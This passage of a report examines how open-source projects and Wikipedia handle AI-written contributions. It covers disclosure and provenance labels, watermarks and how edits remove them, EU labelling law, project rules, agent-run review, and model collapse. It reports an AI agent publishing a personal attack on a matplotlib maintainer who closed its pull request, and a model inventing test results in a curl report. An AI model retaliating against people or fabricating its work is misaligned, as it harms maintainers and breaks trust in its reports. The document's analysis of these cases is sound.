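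LPAR complains that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced them. This is a loss, because with a reliable "Assisted-by" line, researchers could compare how often AI-assisted and other code needs repair. The kernel already has the other data they would need. A commit that repairs an earlier one normally names it in a "Fixes" line, and Beale used these lines to measure how often the kernel's code needed repair. (His paper discloses that an AI model wrote nearly all its text.)

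Labelling was too incomplete for a clean comparison. If AI helped with half of all commits and contributors labelled only a fifth of those, 44% of the unlabelled commits would also be AI-assisted. If 12% of AI-assisted commits and 8% of the others later needed repair, a researcher would find repair rates of 12% among labelled commits and 9.8% among unlabelled ones. The measured difference would be 2.2 percentage points instead of 4. People who follow disclosure rules may also be more careful than those who don't, which could hide the difference altogether.

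### Sign-offs and records of individual lines

The Linux kernel still uses an older label, the "Signed-off-by" line. By adding this line, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the line because only a person can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

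A sign-off gives maintainers someone to question if the code fails. It is weak evidence of careful review, because a contributor can add the line in a second without reading the code. Someone who plans to send one patch and disappear also has little to fear from taking responsibility.

Coding tools can keep a more detailed record without relying on the contributor's memory. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a standard format for these records, which labels ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown in origin. A record can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation in which the user asked for the code.

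Suppose a maintainer of the date library wants to know where line 50 came from. The repository's history shows which commit last changed the line, and the trace for that commit shows that lines 42 to 67 came from a model. If the conversation is available, it may show that the agent tested century years such as 1900, or that it never considered them.

The lookup can fail after ordinary maintenance such as reformatting a file, because the history will then point to the reformatting commit instead of the one with the trace. The trace format can include a hash, a fingerprint of the code that lets software recognise a block that has moved, but changing a single character changes the hash. The first version of the format also doesn't specify where to store traces or what to do when developers combine or rewrite commits, which many projects do routinely.

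Agent Trace has no built-in signature, so someone who can edit a record could change "AI" to "human" unless the storage system prevents it. Code copied from a chatbot in a browser may leave no trace. Cursor states that the standard does not aim to judge the quality of AI contributions. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (April 2026) reported only early interest from teams. The format could suit a company that controls which tools its developers use, but a volunteer project can't make strangers use a compatible tool.

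### Signatures and build attestations

Cryptographic signatures let people check whether code has changed since it was signed. A developer signs a commit with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If an AI agent works on the developer's computer with access to the secret key, its commits pass the same check as the developer's own.

A build attestation does something similar for finished packages. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used set of standards for these attestations. At its higher levels, the service that builds a package signs a statement of which repository and commit it used and how it built the package. A user can then check that the date library on PyPI came from the date library's repository.

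Requiring an attestation that a package came from the project's normal build process would help with some attacks on package registries but not others. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM uploaded their versions with a stolen token, so users who required an attestation could have refused them. In the August 2026 attack that hijacked a project's automatic release process, the attestation could have been genuine, because the project's own system built the malicious package. The xz attacker hid part of the backdoor in release files that were not in the repository. A required attestation would have forced the attacker to put all of it in the repository, where other developers could see it, though they might still have missed it.

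SLSA also has levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to approve each change. An attestation at that level is evidence that a second person approved the change, which is more useful for judging correctness than knowing which computer built the package. But it doesn't show how closely either person reviewed the change.

### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A statistical watermark makes the random choice depend on a secret key, so that someone with the key can later recognise the resulting pattern in the text.

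SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind, watermarks text by running a small tournament to choose each token. The software uses the watermarking key and the last few tokens to give each possible next token a set of random-looking scores. It then draws several candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair goes through to the next round, and the final winner becomes the next token. The text still reads naturally because every candidate was a plausible choice, but high-scoring tokens appear slightly more often than they would without the watermark. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested it on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

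In a simpler kind of watermark, the key marks half of all tokens as favoured at each step. An ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 favoured ones. If the watermark raises their share to 70%, the text contains about 140. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts of that length would contain that many by chance.

A model has fewer free choices when it writes code. After "for year in", a program that needs the variable "years" has to use that name, whether or not the key favours it. Suppose only 40 of 200 tokens could reasonably have been something else. The watermark raises the favoured share to 70% among those 40, while the other 160 stay at 50%, so about 108 tokens are favoured in total. Code without a watermark would reach 108 by chance about one time in seven, so that count is almost no evidence of a watermark.

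The detector can improve on this by ignoring the forced tokens, as Lee, Hong and colleagues (2024) do in *Who Wrote this Code?*. In the example, it would find 28 favoured tokens out of 40, which happens by chance just under 1% of the time. This evidence could support an estimate for a large collection of code, but it is too weak to justify accusing one contributor. A longer program would give clearer results, but typical bug fixes are short.

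Editing removes more of the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token prose passage, the expected count of favoured tokens falls from 140 to no more than 120, and the chance of a false match rises to about one in 350. The loss is larger when the scores depend on earlier tokens, because changing a word also disturbs the scores of the words after it. In code, a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Is The Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) found that such simple changes could easily remove watermarks.

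A maintainer also needs the watermark's key, or a detection service from the company that holds it, and may have to check with several companies. People who run an open model on their own computers can turn the watermark off. Watermarks therefore work best on long, unedited text from cooperative companies' models, and ordinary detectors already handle that kind of text well.

### What European law requires

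Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some labelling compulsory. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged.

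Deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI in professional work, have a separate duty. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must say that AI generated it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, under changes EU negotiators agreed in May.

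The law will probably have only a modest effect on code repositories and Wikipedia. A bug fix for a date library does not inform the public about a matter of public interest, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so most volunteers have no duty to disclose. A company or charity that pays people to write Wikipedia articles is more likely to have that duty, but it could qualify for the exception by reviewing the text and taking editorial responsibility. Article 50 does not specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher might settle for a quick read for style that leaves every false reference in place.

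Providers' duty to mark AI-generated text could help more, because it applies before the text reaches a volunteer. But a mark stored in a file's metadata is lost when someone copies the words into an edit box. Only a watermark in the choice of words could survive copying, and it would be weak in code.

### Does disclosure drive AI use underground?

Contributors have good reasons not to disclose AI use. While the Linux kernel had its disclosure rule, its guidance let maintainers give tool-assisted patches lower priority or reject them without detailed review, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. Reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were much less willing to accept an unexplained change if AI had written it. In the Linux Foundation survey that Zorz describes, about one in five contributors never mentioned their AI use. Of the pull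 requests labelled as slop that Raskin and colleagues collected, only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start.

The penalty gives people a clear incentive to hide AI use, though none of this proves that it is why people don't disclose it. Some don't know about the rule, forget it or think their use was too minor to mention. Enforcement is also difficult. One participant in the kernel discussion wrote that contributors can deny using AI even when a patch has obvious signs of it, because there is no definite proof, and believed this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management code.

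Punishing disclosure, for example by reviewing disclosed AI work last, could also delay careful work. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-written pull requests, and the senders tested 50 of them. If senders disclose their AI use in 40 of the tested pull requests but only five of the untested ones, then 89% of the disclosed pull requests have been tested, compared with 18% of the undisclosed ones.

A project can reduce the problem by treating disclosed work no worse than other work and using the disclosure only to decide what to look for. Kroah-Hartman's original position was close to this. If he suspected that someone had left out the disclosure line, he would ask, and anyone who lied would bear the responsibility. This could work with regular contributors, whose reputation in the project is worth more to them than one patch, but it is a weak deterrent for strangers.

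### Does origin say anything about correctness?

Linus Torvalds argued in the kernel discussion that developers should understand what they are doing and that their choice of tools is irrelevant. He sarcastically suggested that the project could also ban compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, to make developers prove their understanding.

Torvalds's position is well supported as a standard for accepting code. The studies of merged code found no clear difference in defects per line between AI and human work, so judging patches by whether AI or a person wrote them would reject many good ones and accept many bad ones.

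Knowing that a contribution came from AI can still help a reviewer. Wiki Education's audit did not compare flagged articles with unflagged ones, but it found so many unsupported claims in the flagged articles that a patroller who suspects AI text has good reason to check the references before the grammar. Knowing which model wrote a contribution can also help after publication, if that model turns out to make a particular mistake and someone needs to find its other work.

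Copyright is a separate reason to keep the information. LPAR points out that purely AI-generated material can't be copyrighted in the United States, and that people who register a mixed work must identify the AI-generated parts. The blog warns that companies could then ignore the kernel's licence, which requires them to share changes to the code when they distribute it. That seems unlikely for the kernel as a whole, which contains more than thirty years of human work, but more plausible for a new project that AI has written almost entirely.

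### Recording the check instead

If a project mainly wants to know whether a contribution works, it can ask for a record of what someone checked. The record would state the claim, the method, the person or system that did the check, and the exact version checked. Below are example records for the leap-year fix and for a paragraph about a beetle's length.

| Entry | Leap-year fix | Wikipedia paragraph |
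| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | 1900 is not a leap year, but 2000 is | The beetle is nine millimetres long |
| Method | A new test failed on the old code and passed on the new code | An editor opened the source and found the measurement on page 14 |
| Checked by | The contributor, then the project's test system | A named editor |
| Version | The commit that contains the fix | The article's revision and the source's edition |
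| Not checked | Other calendars | The paragraph's other claims |

The "Not checked" entry is especially useful because it shows the next reviewer where to spend time. The kernel's current guidance includes a similar requirement. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to write a reproducer, then write a fix, build it and verify that it works. If it can't do one of these, it must say so in the report, because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

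Projects already record some checks, but inconsistently. LWN found that 50.2% of commits in version 6.15 of the Linux kernel, released in May 2025, had a "Reviewed-by" line and 9.7% had a "Tested-by" line. Many of the others will have had some review, since the maintainer who accepts a patch does not always add a line for it. But even in the kernel, which has unusually strict habits, someone reading the history can't tell which ones.

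Verification records can be false too. A contributor can write "Tested-by" without running anything, and a language model can invent test results, as one did in a report to curl describing a debugging session that never took place. The best protection is a check that somebody else can repeat. If the contributor supplies the leap-year test, the project's own system can run it on both versions of the code in seconds, so nobody has to trust the contributor's account. The system could also sign the result, using the same technology as a build attestation. In-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software, already has a format for test results.

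AI can produce some of this evidence. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, a system for testing kernel bugs that an AI reviewer has reported with only a written explanation. ReproCue replays old bugs to learn which steps must happen, and in what order, to trigger a fault in each part of the kernel. Two AI agents then use this to try to write a program that demonstrates the new bug. A maintainer can run a working program instead of working through the explanation. If the program doesn't work, the bug may still be real, because the agents may have missed a way to trigger it.

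A repeatable test is harder to provide for whether a feature belongs in the project or whether a paragraph describes a dispute fairly. In those cases, the record can only name the person who made the judgment and give their reasons. Writing those reasons takes reviewers' time, so requiring a full record for every small change could lengthen a project's review queue. It makes more sense for contributors to write most of the record and for reviewers to rerun the tests or open a sample of the sources.

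## Which rules have projects and Wikipedia adopted, and do they work?

Most popular projects that have a rule about AI accept AI-written code, usually on condition that a person has read and tested it. It is much harder to say whether these rules work, because researchers have counted the policies and asked maintainers which ones they favour, but hardly any have measured whether a rule reduces unchecked contributions.

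Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 of the most popular GitHub repositories and found an AI policy in 245, about 12%. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 by hand.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
| --- | --- |
| AI allowed or encouraged for code | 83.3% |
| AI forbidden for code | 14.9% |
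| A person must review, understand or test the work | 67.3% |
| Contributors must disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| The human contributor is responsible for the work | 43.4% |
| AI forbidden in comments and discussions | 27.8% |

These rules are new and still changing. Of 92 files that deal only with AI contributions, maintainers created 84 in 2026, and they have already revised about half. The search would have missed rules kept only on a project's website, so 12% is probably a little low. Even so, most popular projects evidently still have no written rule.

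### Bans on AI-written content

Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that code from a language model is tainted, so developers need written approval from its core team before adding any. Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, also has a ban. Rahman and colleagues link such restrictions to concerns about provenance, quality and accountability.

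The best argument for a total ban is that testing can't show where code came from. A model can reproduce code from its training data almost word for word, and a fix that works might still break the licence of the project it came from. A total ban also saves maintainers from deciding how much AI use to allow. The Godot game engine project had to define "substantial" code for its AI policy, and it presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial.

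Wikipedia's bans cover article text. In March 2026, editors of the English edition voted 44 to 2 for a guideline against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for copyediting and translation. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Its editors may still use AI to proofread their own text, to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully, and to do other tasks, such as finding sources.

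The condition on translation addresses the kind of mistake that editors found in the Open Knowledge Association's articles, where references changed or new ones appeared without explanation. But patrollers can't see whether a translator checked anything, and they struggle to distinguish an editor's paragraph polished by a chatbot from one the chatbot wrote. The exceptions make the ban fairer but also harder to enforce.

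English Wikipedia's rule for fast deletion, G15, is narrower and easier to apply. It lets an administrator delete a page without the usual discussion if the page contains clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as a chatbot's reply to its user or references that don't exist. One argument for it, quoted by 404 Media, was that editors need to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people can generate it. The rule makes that possible in the crudest cases, but it does little about real sources that don't support the text, which were far more common than invented ones in Wiki Education's audit.

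### Limits on who can contribute

Other rules apply to the sender rather than the content. GitHub lets maintainers restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators, turn them off entirely or temporarily limit what certain users can do. It has also considered letting projects refuse any pull request that isn't linked to an existing issue. PocketBase, a database tool, has restricted pull requests to collaborators because of what its maintainers call "LLM spam". Outsiders who have fixed a bug can still open an issue and link to their own copy of the code.

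A less drastic approach is Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto that requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for newcomers before they can take part. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, also keeps a public list of people it has denounced for sending AI slop. The list blocks them from contributing again, and other projects may use it too. Sharing the list saves work, but a mistaken entry could shut someone out of several projects.

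An endorsement is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The attacker who put a backdoor in xz had sent useful changes for about two years and could easily have found an endorser. Endorsement should work better against people who send many careless changes to projects they have never used, since few of them will know anyone on those projects.

Some projects have stopped taking outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two, tldraw (a toolkit for drawing on web pages) and Flue (a framework for building AI agents). Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion, so the project keeps the bug report or idea and its own team decides how to write the code. This makes sense if code has become the easy part of a contribution. But somebody still has to read the issues, and curl's experience with vulnerability reports suggests that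 reading them can overwhelm a project too.

### Asking contributors to explain their work

About two-thirds of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied require substantial human involvement, which often means that contributors must understand their changes and be able to answer questions about them. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, a tool for programming in Rust, want "a human in the loop who understands the work". A few projects reject this requirement. Contributors to gemini-voyager, for example, needn't understand every line their agent wrote.

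Models can write explanations too, which may be why some projects that welcome AI-written code still forbid AI-written comments. A conversation is a harder test than a prepared description because the contributor has to respond to objections and revise the work. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking why the change is needed and which alternatives failed, questions that someone who has worked on the problem can answer in a minute. They acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly agents will learn to pass such tests.

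STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a similar rule. Each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work, though authors may use AI to produce it. This is reasonable for a paper that took months, but would be unreasonable for a two-line bug fix.

A contributor may explain a wrong fix fluently, or send a correct one without knowing why it works. Asking for an explanation helps maintainers learn whether the contributor could repair the code later. To find out whether the fix works, they are better off asking for a test they can run.

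### What happened at Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion, a library that programs use to query data, combined several of these rules in the autumn of 2026. It had about 300 open pull requests that summer and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

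In October, Andrew Lamb (2026) explained in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* how this had changed his work as a maintainer. He used to give newcomers priority because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. By then, many newcomers were sending long descriptions and a lot of code, but little about the problem they were solving. When he commented, he often got what looked like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He learned little from these exchanges and doubted that the contributors learned much either. Meanwhile, established contributors could wait weeks for his review, and larger improvements to the library made less progress than he wanted.

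Lamb therefore decided to prioritize pull requests from people who use the software, previous contributors and established GitHub accounts, as well as those that another contributor had already approved.

The project also changed its rules, as Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reported on 1 December:

- Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open at once, not counting drafts.
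- Agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close unsupervised ones sooner.
- A script labels unusually prolific authors. Maintainers close their pull requests if they don't answer review comments or reply with unedited AI output.
- Automatic tests run in the contributor's own copy of the repository, using the contributor's allowance of computing time on GitHub.

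The last change cut the wait for tests to start from more than seven hours on the worst days to minutes. The number of open pull requests was still climbing, however, and Lamb didn't expect that to stop.

A limit per person can't stop a backlog from growing if the number of people keeps rising. With three open pull requests each, 167 contributors can fill a queue of 500, and they can open a new one as soon as an old one closes. The limit mainly makes contributors choose which changes matter most to them, which Lamb found useful in deciding where to spend his time. The testing change worked even though submissions kept coming, because each contributor supplied the computing time for their own tests, but reviewers' time doesn't grow with the number of contributors.

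Lamb also began asking for changes much more often, even after someone else had approved a pull request. One contribution with more than 1,200 changed lines shrank to 191 lines that clearly showed how the program's behaviour would change. In another case, several contributors sent patches that each made one kind of query work but caused wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting them and started on a general design. Lamb chose these examples, but they are good ones because each patch looked plausible on its own. Such reviews improve the code but take longer.

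The number of open pull requests is an imperfect measure of success. If maintainers now spend their time on the changes that matter, DataFusion could be better off with 600 open pull requests than it was with 300. The time regular contributors wait for a review would be a better measure, but Lamb gives no figures for how that has changed.

### Agents that review and write fixes

DataFusion also had a problem with its reviewers. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve changes because a coding agent approved them, apparently without much checking of their own, and that the code suffers. These approvals are recorded as human ones, although they rely on the tool's judgment.

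A project can at least test how well its review tool works. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) recommends giving review agents the project's documentation and verification tools, then trying them on pull requests that people have already reviewed. This would roughly show maintainers the error rate that Baltes and colleagues want projects to know before letting a tool decide alone.

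Vercel, a web-hosting company, goes further with its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications that is downloaded over 20 million times a week. By late June 2026 the toolkit had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up a team of agents in which one reproduces a bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it. A person then decides whether to merge. Four weeks later, by the company's count, the agents were writing 25–35% of merged pull requests and closing 70–80% of issues.

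Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, argues that a project has good reason to trust its own agents more than a stranger's. If the same agent with the same instructions has repeatedly fixed a certain kind of bug, maintainers have a track record to rely on. This is a sensible answer to the loss of signals that AI has caused, because the project controls the setup that produced the record. But the figures come from Vercel, and an agent can close an issue without solving it. Vercel also built its own web app and testing environments for the agents, which few volunteer projects could do.

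Astro, a framework for building websites, has a similar system. Its agents reproduce a reported bug and suggest a fix, then ask the person who reported the bug to confirm that the fix works before a maintainer looks at it. This last step is especially useful because that person has the program that went wrong, so the check doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Fred Schott, who created Astro, told MacManus that the project had regained control of its issues after five years of falling behind. User confirmation works better for bugs than for new features, and it won't show whether the fix breaks something for other users.

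### Which remedies do maintainers favour?

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and drew up a list of 11 remedies. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Remedy | Likely or very likely to adopt |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter automatic tests and checks | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | 67% |
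| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Asking about plans or permission before review | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% |
| Flagging risky submissions, for example by account age or size | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent and plan before the code | 43% |
| Verified identity or endorsement by trusted members | 39% |
| More people to sort submissions | 34% |

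The two most popular remedies mostly use tools that projects already have, while the least popular needs extra volunteers, whom many projects don't have. Opinion on AI reviewers was sharply divided, with 39% unlikely to adopt them.

These percentages show what people expect to do, which is weak evidence about what would help. Disclosure, for example, had 63% support, yet the Linux kernel's maintainers tried requiring it and gave up. The last remedy on the list, more people to sort submissions, is the only one that directly adds human reviewing time.

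In Rahman and colleagues' survey of code reviewers, 66.5% want an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they start reviewing it, and 56.9% want a clear description. Only 13.4% put AI-written work last. If they suspect that a newcomer has sent careless AI output, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understand it, and 38.1% would want the newcomer to discuss the issue first. Just 12.6% would close a pull request because it looks like unmodified AI output.

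Written policies are harsher. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against AI slop in the policies they studied, and the most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning or blocking users (39) and refusing autonomous agents (26). Rahman and colleagues suggest that individual reviewers may prefer to leave contributors a way to participate, while projects that receive many such pull requests write rules for closing them. They also note that people may have given answers that made them look kind. Respondents were describing what they would do in general, so the results may not predict how they would treat such a pull request after dozens of others that week.

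The survey also casts some doubt on rules based on a sender's profile. Over 80% of respondents gave a lot of weight to a newcomer's professional response to feedback and to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% gave a lot of weight to an active GitHub profile. Lamb, however, uses account history to decide what to read first. Account history is quicker to check than a conversation, which matters more as the queue grows, but people can build it up with AI-written changes.

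### Has anyone measured the effect of the rules?

A 2026 study of GitHub repositories by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich comes closest to directly testing whether such rules work. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure of AI use, richer discussion during review and differences in code quality. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes reviews in these projects as more extensive.

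This is encouraging, but it is only an association. Projects with attentive maintainers may be more likely both to write a policy and to discuss changes at length. Longer reviews could mean more careful checking or simply more work for the same people.

Counts of bad submissions are no better a test of whether the rules work. Maintainers adopted most of the dedicated AI policies in 2026, the same year that the number of pull requests they labelled as slop rose sharply. The rise doesn't show that the policies failed, because projects tend to write a rule when a problem is getting worse, and having one gives them more reason to label violations. The jump in English Wikipedia's warning tags for suspected AI text came three months before the guideline, so it can't show whether the guideline worked.

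Measures that don't depend on strangers' cooperation have the clearest effects. DataFusion's tests started sooner once contributors supplied the computing time, and curl's maintainers felt relief within days when they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Refusing submissions reliably reduces the work, but that reduction doesn't measure what the project loses.

### What happens to newcomers?

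Newcomers were already having a harder time before most of these rules existed. Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, studied 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issues" so that beginners can find them. The merge rate for newcomers' pull requests on these tasks fell from 61.9% in the year to June 2023 to 42.2% in the year to June 2025. Projects also gave the label to a smaller share of issues from January 2024, although newcomers remained just as interested in the labelled issues.

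AI may have contributed to both changes, but the evidence is anecdotal. The video downloader yt-dlp introduced protections against spam in August 2024, and its use of the label then dropped sharply. Godot did not apply the label to any issue for 17 months, during which it changed its contribution rules to reduce spam. Other projects' use of the label also fell, without any visible change of policy.

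Rules that turn strangers away could make this worse, and GitHub accepts that its restrictions may most affect first-time contributors who mean well. But doing nothing also hurts them. Suppose the date library receives 100 pull requests a month from newcomers, 20 of them careful, and has time to review 40. If reviewers choose at random, they will read about eight of the careful ones. Now suppose a rule closes 90% of the careless pull requests and, by mistake, a quarter of the careful ones. That leaves 23, including 15 careful ones, and reviewers can read them all. Careful newcomers as a group would do better with the rule unless it closed more than 60% of their pull requests.

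The five whose work the rule wrongly closes still lose out, so an easy appeal helps. Vitest, a testing tool, labels suspicious pull requests "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds, so a careful newcomer can keep one open with a single comment. Lamb's priorities are harder on newcomers, who need a track record to get a review but can't build one without reviews. He acknowledges the problem but is confident that motivated people will find a way around it.

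The loss of future maintainers would take years to show. Afroz and colleagues describe a "rigidity trap", in which a project that closes itself off looks stable at first because its maintainers have less to do, but nobody is learning to replace them. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* warns that coding agents could also do the beginners' tasks themselves. Organisers of unitaryHACK, a community event for new contributors, report that reviewing unverified AI-written submissions now takes up time that maintainers used to spend on mentoring.

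Lamb reasonably counters that open source has become much less valuable as a place to learn programming, because AI tools explain things faster and better than an overworked maintainer can. That may well be true of programming in general, but it is less reassuring for a project that needs people who know its code and whom its maintainers trust enough to take over.

Some projects deliberately try to protect newcomers' chances to learn. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) identifies this as one of the main aims behind AI policies. Hora and colleagues found two policy changes that forbid using AI on easy issues that come with instructions. That seems a better use of a ban than applying it to the whole project, because such issues are set aside so that someone can learn from doing them.

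### Bans that are hard to enforce

A ban on all AI-written code depends mostly on contributors' honesty, since detectors can't reliably judge a short bug fix. It therefore keeps out careful people who follow rules but not those willing to lie. The ban still helps when AI output is obvious, because a maintainer can close the submission by pointing to the rule instead of spending an hour on the code's faults. But maintainers who act on suspicion alone are likely to make mistakes. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, doesn't penalise AI use but rejects pull requests if its maintainers suspect that the contributor has hidden it.

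Fully autonomous agents are somewhat easier to recognise, because they may open many pull requests in a short time or identify themselves as AI. Some projects write instructions for them. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instructs agents without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This requires no extra work from the maintainers, but an operator can tell the agent to ignore it.

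Refusing an agent's contribution can also provoke a personal attack on the maintainer. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had set the task aside to help human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally for refusing its code. A human contributor who did this would risk their reputation with other projects, but an agent has little to lose, and its operator can give it a new account. Even one such attack could make a volunteer hesitate to refuse another contribution.

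People have argued over the rules too. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) cites a petition to keep AI-written code out of the core of Node.js, another system for running JavaScript. Hora and colleagues mention a public argument in LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, about how its AI policy fits with its code of conduct.

### The case for accepting AI-assisted work

A total ban excludes good AI-written code along with the bad, and it takes away help that some contributors need. Robles and German point out that AI can help people understand unfamiliar code and express their ideas more clearly. Directus, a tool for managing data, lets contributors use AI to draft or translate their messages, which helps good programmers who write poor English.

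Openness can bring a project more people as well as more code, as it did for curl. NetBox, a tool for keeping track of computer networks, removed its ban on AI-written pull requests and gave coding agents instructions instead. The instructions could improve the pull requests it receives, since an agent that reads the project's conventions is more likely to follow them.

The argument for openness is weakest in projects where nobody has time to answer newcomers. Curl has a full-time lead developer and Vercel can pay engineers to run its agents, but a volunteer with three hours a week has neither advantage. A low limit on open pull requests and a required test that the project's system can run will probably help that volunteer more than a ban, because these rules apply to every contributor and don't require guessing whether AI wrote the code.

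## Does training on AI-written material make later models worse?

It can. Models that train repeatedly on their own unchecked output get worse, and they lose rare cases first. But most experiments that show this discard the human-written data after each round, which AI developers don't do. The damage is much smaller when the older data remains in the training set, and AI-written material that has passed a good check can even improve a model.

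### How much AI-written text could reach a model?

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and many start from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies billions of pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* analyzes 5.1 million of those pages, from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for errors in the AI detectors it used, it estimates that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share varies greatly across the web.

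| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
| --- | --- |
| All pages | about 24% |
| On the most linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least linked sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |

The most linked group has only about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. The least linked group contains small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

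The share of pages with AI text can differ between the web and a model's training data. The study counts a page as containing AI text even if a person wrote it and AI only edited it. Developers filter the archive and give some sources more weight than others. If a developer took 70% of its pages from the most linked sites and 30% from the least linked, about 16% of the pages would contain AI text. It could lower that share further by using snapshots from before 2022, which contain hardly any AI text. Training data also includes books and code, which the 24% figure doesn't cover.

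Developers may also raise the share on purpose by having a model rephrase web pages or write textbooks. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares these two kinds of synthetic (machine-generated) text with natural text. The 24% is therefore good evidence that developers now encounter a lot of AI text when they collect data, but it doesn't show how much of it they train their models on.

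### How a model can collapse

"Model collapse" is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. A model with only two numbers is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose a researcher measures n beetles, whose lengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the lengths differ. The researcher fits a normal distribution to the sample by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the observed lengths most probable. The fitted mean is the sample mean, x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance of the n lengths from x̄.

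On average, this fitted variance is slightly too small, because x̄ is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. For any sample,

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², since the mean of n measurements has a variance of σ²/n. This leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives the expected fitted variance:

(1 − 1/n)σ²

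The researcher now forgets the real beetles, draws n artificial lengths from the fitted distribution and fits a new one to those. The variance shrinks by the same factor on average, so after t rounds its expected value is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗσ²

The loss of variance depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Over 100 rounds, the expected variance would fall to about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰) with 100 beetles per round, but by only about 0.01% with a million per round.

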